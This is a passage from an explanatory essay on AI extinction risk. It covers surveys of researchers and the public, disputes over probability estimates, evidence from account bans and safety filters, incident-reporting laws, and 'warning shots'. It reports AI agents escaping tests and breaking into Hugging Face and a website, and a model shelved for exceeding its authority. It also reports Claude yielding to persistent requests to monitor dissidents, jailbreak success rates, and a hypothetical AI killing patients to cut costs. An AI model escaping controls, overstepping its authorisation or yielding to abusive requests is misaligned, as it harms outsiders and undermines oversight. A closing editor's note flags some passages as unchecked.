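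The bias may well be smaller than this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitations don't mention risk and that hardly anyone quits after seeing the questions. In 2023, researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Committed worriers therefore can't have produced that median by responding in large numbers. The same finding also weakens the case for quoting the numbers as expert knowledge, because many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the subject.

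Sharing the concern also doesn't mean that a researcher supports a pause. In the latest survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More researchers worried about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

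The researchers answered before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, and opinion may have shifted since. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about nine or ten points even if the sample was random, so the true share could still be the 34% found earlier. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The three surveys used different samples and questions, so the rise in their figures may not reflect a change in opinion.

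Specialists in AI risk sound even more alarmed, partly because they answer a broader question. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports on a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic on current trends. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify. The experts also differed over which risks concerned them most. When asked for their top three concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any risk, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

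### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They made the case in 2024 and republished it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no tested theory of how it would. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can forecast an unprecedented event.

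They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because numbers usually come from some sound method. They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a bare percentage doesn't provide one. They don't accuse the forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

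Grace accepts that the estimates are rough, but replies that every policy involves a guess about the future. A government that speeds up AI development is also assuming something about how much harm AI will do. That is true, but it doesn't follow that an average of researchers' guesses is the right one to use. Her stronger reply is that people had often claimed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey results disprove this even if every probability in them is worthless. Alexander used the survey similarly, to counter the charge that companies invented the fear.

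*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes an attempt to make such forecasts easier to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for measuring how well experts predict events, is part of a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The smaller disasters may happen soon enough to show which forecasters are accurate. The systems currently put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

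When researchers put the AI Impacts question to language models, the average answer was 10.2%, and the models agreed with one another far more closely than people do. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. But models learn from much the same text, including articles about these surveys, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

### What the two sides disagree about

Recorded arguments can show why people reach such different answers, even though surveys can't show who is right. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include leading AI optimists and pessimists. The models broke each argument into premises and classified these as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic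 one on the same topic to find the premises on which the speakers contradicted each other.

The two sides of the debate about extinction rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress, with defences improving alongside attacks, as spam filters did. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks controlling them permanently would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

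Speakers arguing about AI companions often disagreed about what counts as real human connection, which more data on loneliness won't settle. But evidence could settle at least some of the dispute about extinction, for instance by showing whether engineers can reliably correct AI systems after they misbehave.

Pessimists used slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists, averaging 5.85 against 5.47 across all topics. This gives only a little support to Pinker's complaint about long chains of assumptions. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully.

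Podcast guests aren't typical of researchers, and in about three quarters of cases the models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. The study also covers only the reasons people gave. Someone with money in AI could sincerely make LeCun's argument and find it convincing partly because of that investment. Still, the arguments on both sides have enough substance that social incentives can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

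### What the public thinks

In October 2025, a year before Coxon's warning, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control.

"Somewhat likely" could mean a 5% chance to one person and 60% to another, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans expect to die because of AI. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People who fear AI can reasonably go on using it, though SmarterArticles calls this strange. One person who gives up a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, just as one person who stops flying hardly affects the climate.

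Most polls ask about AI in general, so they provide little evidence of how many people worry about extinction. Someone who expects AI to have a bad effect may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Pew also asked people in 25 countries that year whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

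Other international surveys also find large differences between countries. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* summarises Stanford University's latest annual report on AI, which found that optimism about AI is highest in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. Only Australians and Indians are more nervous about AI than Americans, who have the least trust in their own government to regulate it. Surveys of Americans are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond to a warning about AI.

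Support for rules is widespread, but survey questions often leave unclear what kind of rules people want. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found 83% in favour of regulating AI or slowing it down, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. That figure could include both people who want better privacy laws and people who want to shut down the data centres. In the same poll, 65% thought American companies should pace development even without an agreement with China. This result is more informative because it directly addresses Ted Cruz's objection to a pause, though the institute may have chosen wording that helped its cause.

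### Whether people know how many others worry

People may keep quiet about a fear because they wrongly think few others share it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last a long time because each person takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't afraid. The students in the smoke-filled room may have misled one another in this way. Public opinion on climate policy is a larger example. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans' average guess was between 37% and 43%.

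The AI field shows signs of something similar. Grace described such a mistake when remarking that people often assumed nobody in the field was worried, and Coxon said that senior colleagues expressed more fear in private than in public. After he resigned, others came forward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who sympathises with them, calls this a "preference cascade" in *AI #189*, where people reveal a view they had been hiding once they see others do so.

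But the summer's incidents may have changed people's minds, or the attention Coxon received may have made speaking out more attractive. Some worried researchers also evidently feel able to speak out while employed. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

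A survey could test whether AI researchers underestimate their colleagues' concern by asking them for their own estimate of the risk and their guess at their colleagues' median. If the guesses were far too low, that would help explain why some researchers keep quiet. It wouldn't prove that speaking up has bad consequences for them, because they could also get a false impression from reading scornful columns. The survey would also need a question about what respondents think would happen to them if they spoke up.

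### Where the dismissal comes from

Most of the scorn probably doesn't come from the public, since so many people share at least a vague version of the fear. Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts who answered a 2026 survey agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. But someone can think governments are falling behind without believing that AI might kill everyone.

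Researchers are divided, and many who reject the warnings give reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of extinction. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily make a deadly virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. These are objections to the evidence, and it would be unfair to call them dismissal, just as it would be unfair to call every warning alarmist.

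Open scorn seems most common among commentators and some politicians, including Trump, though this impression comes from prominent cases and nobody has done a count. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that critics have argued mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and rarely in academic work. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but the observation is easy to check. Critics may see little point in writing a long paper against a view they consider absurd. A joke also fits into a short column more easily than a careful answer does, and far more people will read a column than a paper.

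Politicians also read those columns, and if they mistake the mockery for public opinion, they may underestimate how much voters worry about AI, as state legislators misjudged what voters wanted from disaster spending.

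## What record prevented AI harm leaves

A politician judging warnings about AI could ask what harm anyone has prevented so far. AI companies could show her how many users they have banned, how well their safeguards perform in tests, and which products they decided not to release. These records show that the companies took precautions, but they usually don't prove that a disaster would have happened otherwise.

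### What a banned account proves

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That is more than sixteen times the 690,000 reported for the same months of 2025 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The increase doesn't measure the change in harm prevented, because the company may have had more users or become better at spotting offenders, and the total includes people whose only offence was to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic also banned some accounts by mistake, and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals.

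The number of bans can even rise because bans fail. Suppose a company bans 100 fraudsters. Ten give up, 30 switch to a rival's model, and 60 open new accounts, which the company later bans too. It can now report 160 bans, although it has stopped only ten people for certain.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a hidden service that gave virus researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the service's accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The service also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise warns that the people OpenAI catches may be using several companies' models.

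A ban can also come too late. One person used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the system runs on local computers and doesn't need Claude.

Another of Anthropic's cases is better evidence that a safeguard worked. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan risky bird flu experiments. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, so the filters probably reduced the help the researcher got. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm, so the filters didn't necessarily prevent an attack.

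Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. WDBO, an American news station, points out that the company published them while preparing to sell shares and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation. Readers have reason to wonder what it left out. But it did include some embarrassing cases, such as one in which Claude refused a request from people monitoring Chinese dissidents and then gave in when they kept asking.

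In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk posed by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse related to hacking. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores count harm that might have happened as well as harm that did, and Anthropic's staff calculated them with some help from Claude.

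### Operations that nobody noticed

In the about 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of users who worked together, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some of them spread propaganda, and OpenAI rates these by how far their messages travelled. It gave one operation the lowest rating because most of its posts attracted little or no attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another operation that seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

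If OpenAI catches a campaign early, the campaign will have a small audience for that reason. The low rating could therefore result from either a successful ban or a trivial threat, so a sceptic could reasonably ask why it matters that OpenAI banned people who had almost no audience.

The clearest evidence of danger comes from an operation that OpenAI caught late. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that ran a fake think tank. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the campaign received OpenAI's first rating of five, the second-highest level, because politicians in several countries seem to have commented publicly on its claims. Even the operators' boasts don't reliably show what OpenAI stopped, because the operators had asked OpenAI's models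 to find events they could take credit for.

### The same model with and without filters

Companies can measure a safeguard's effect directly by testing a model with and without it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test using 10,000 simulated attempts to trick Claude into giving forbidden information. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the new filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters also made Claude refuse slightly more harmless requests and increased the computation required by about 24%.

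This is much better evidence than a count of bans, because the filter is the only difference between the two results. But it measures answers withheld, and nobody knows how many of those answers would have led to harm. If 1,000 people made such attempts, the filters would withhold about 816 answers, and if one answer in 1,000 led to a serious crime, that would prevent about 0.8 crimes on average. Real attackers also learn from failure. When Anthropic invited the public to defeat the filters in February 2025, four people got through every stage of the challenge within about a week.

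### A model the public never used

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Shelving a finished product is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI saw a serious problem. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented a disaster. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back. If the public never uses this version, nobody will see what it would have done.

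People could check whether Frances Kelsey's caution about thalidomide was justified by looking at West Germany, where the drug was sold. They could check OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 by looking at the copy that outsiders published. Outsiders could learn something similar about GPT-6.1 Astra if a rival released an equally capable model with the same fault, but that release would expose the public to the danger OpenAI had tried to avoid.

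### Crash tests without seatbelts

People also disagree about what incidents in AI tests show. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) asks readers to imagine engineers who remove a car's seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes before a crash test. Many dummies "die", and the public concludes that cars are inherently unsafe. Hanania thinks most of the more worrying AI security incidents are like this. He accepts that there are reasons for concern but considers some of the coverage too alarmist.

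Others read the same incidents as evidence of what the safeguards prevent. Both readings can be right. A crash without a seatbelt is weak evidence of the risk to a driver who wears one, but it shows what the seatbelt has to protect her from. To learn how well it protects her, engineers have to repeat the crash with the seatbelt on. If AI products are safe because of their safeguards, that is also a reason to credit the people who insisted on them.

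The analogy fails for tests that harmed outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company, and *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another agent broke into a real website. A closer comparison would be a test car that crashed through the laboratory wall and hit someone in the street. The analogy also fails for theft, because someone who stole an AI model could run it without the company's filters, while a stolen car still has its seatbelts.

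Hanania adds that the risks of a new technology usually appear quickly, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. That is often true, but manufacturers had been selling CFCs for about forty years before chemists warned about the ozone layer.

### Three checks on "we prevented it"

A company can make its claims of prevention impossible to refute by crediting its safeguards when nothing goes wrong and, when something does, saying the danger was real and calling for more safeguards. Critics say predictions of AI catastrophe are also impossible to refute.

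Three checks would make such a claim easier to refute:

- a comparison with what happens without the safeguard
- a forecast that the company publishes, with a date, before anyone knows the result
- an independent verifier who can examine the evidence

The press account of GPT-6.1 Astra relies on OpenAI's internal tests, so outsiders can't use it to make any of these checks. OpenAI could allow such checks without releasing the model, for example by letting an outside laboratory set 1,000 tasks for both the shelved version and a repaired one. Before the test, OpenAI might predict that the shelved version would exceed its authority in at least 50 tasks and the repaired version in no more than five.

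If the laboratory counted 60 for the shelved version and three for the repaired one, it would confirm both the fault and the repair. If it counted only four for the shelved version, OpenAI would have overestimated the problem. The laboratory would need permission to publish either result. Even a good result would show only that OpenAI had corrected a fault, because a model that exceeds its authority in a test has not caused an accident.

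### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA's analysts remove the names and alert the people who can fix the problem. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

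The system has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 arriving annually in recent years. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a hazard is. But a report makes a near miss useful even if nobody praises the pilot who avoided the crash. For instance, it can show that a runway sign is confusing, so the airport can replace it.

### What AI companies must report

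The new laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report harm that has already happened. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most capable models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

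The definition does cover one kind of near miss. A company must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agents were taking part in a test. From 2027, the emergency services office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report.

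In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of a model, within five days.

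The US federal government had not announced any compulsory reporting by mid-November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal repercussions. The second idea is closer to the aviation system. But a 2015 law that already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks was due to lapse in early December.

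Aviation's methods won't transfer easily to AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft to the same airports, so a report of one crew's mistake is useful to many others. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Companies may also fear that a report will help their rivals or reduce their share price. Still, if engineers could report near misses confidentially to an independent body, they would not have to choose between staying silent and resigning publicly.

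### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that would convince everyone else before a larger one happened. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, calls this hope callous and thinks it is mistaken in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). PauseAI US campaigns for a pause in developing the most capable AI.

She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some people don't believe the investigators, and others start arguing about end-of-life care.

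Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She had studied the debate over whether machines could master language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she concluded that AI would surpass people in her lifetime. She left her job and founded PauseAI US months later. She thinks ChatGPT was a warning to many other people too, because almost everyone had believed that computers couldn't talk like that. But she argues that the public will understand later events only if campaigners explain the danger beforehand, and that even experts have wasted warnings by arguing over whether an event counts as one.

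A commenter on her essay quotes a related argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that people infer that an event was a warning shot rather than observe it. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily fix.

Another commenter, Stefan Torges, is more hopeful. He cites political science research suggesting that governments can make large changes for a short period after a shock. He notes that ChatGPT led to a burst of policymaking, although much of it didn't last. But he agrees with Elmore that people can use such a period well only if they have prepared for it.

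The history of thalidomide supports both. The disaster in Europe helped the 1962 American drug law pass, but Senator Kefauver had begun his hearings on the drug industry in 1959, before Kelsey received Merrell's application.

<!-- Editor's note, not part of the section: (1) Illinois is missing because no supplied page covered its reporting duties and I could not confirm them; New York appears instead. (2) No supplied page covered the filter test, GPT-6.1 Astra, aviation reporting, or the California, New York and EU duties. Those passages rest on background knowledge and the supplied digest and need checking before publication. -->
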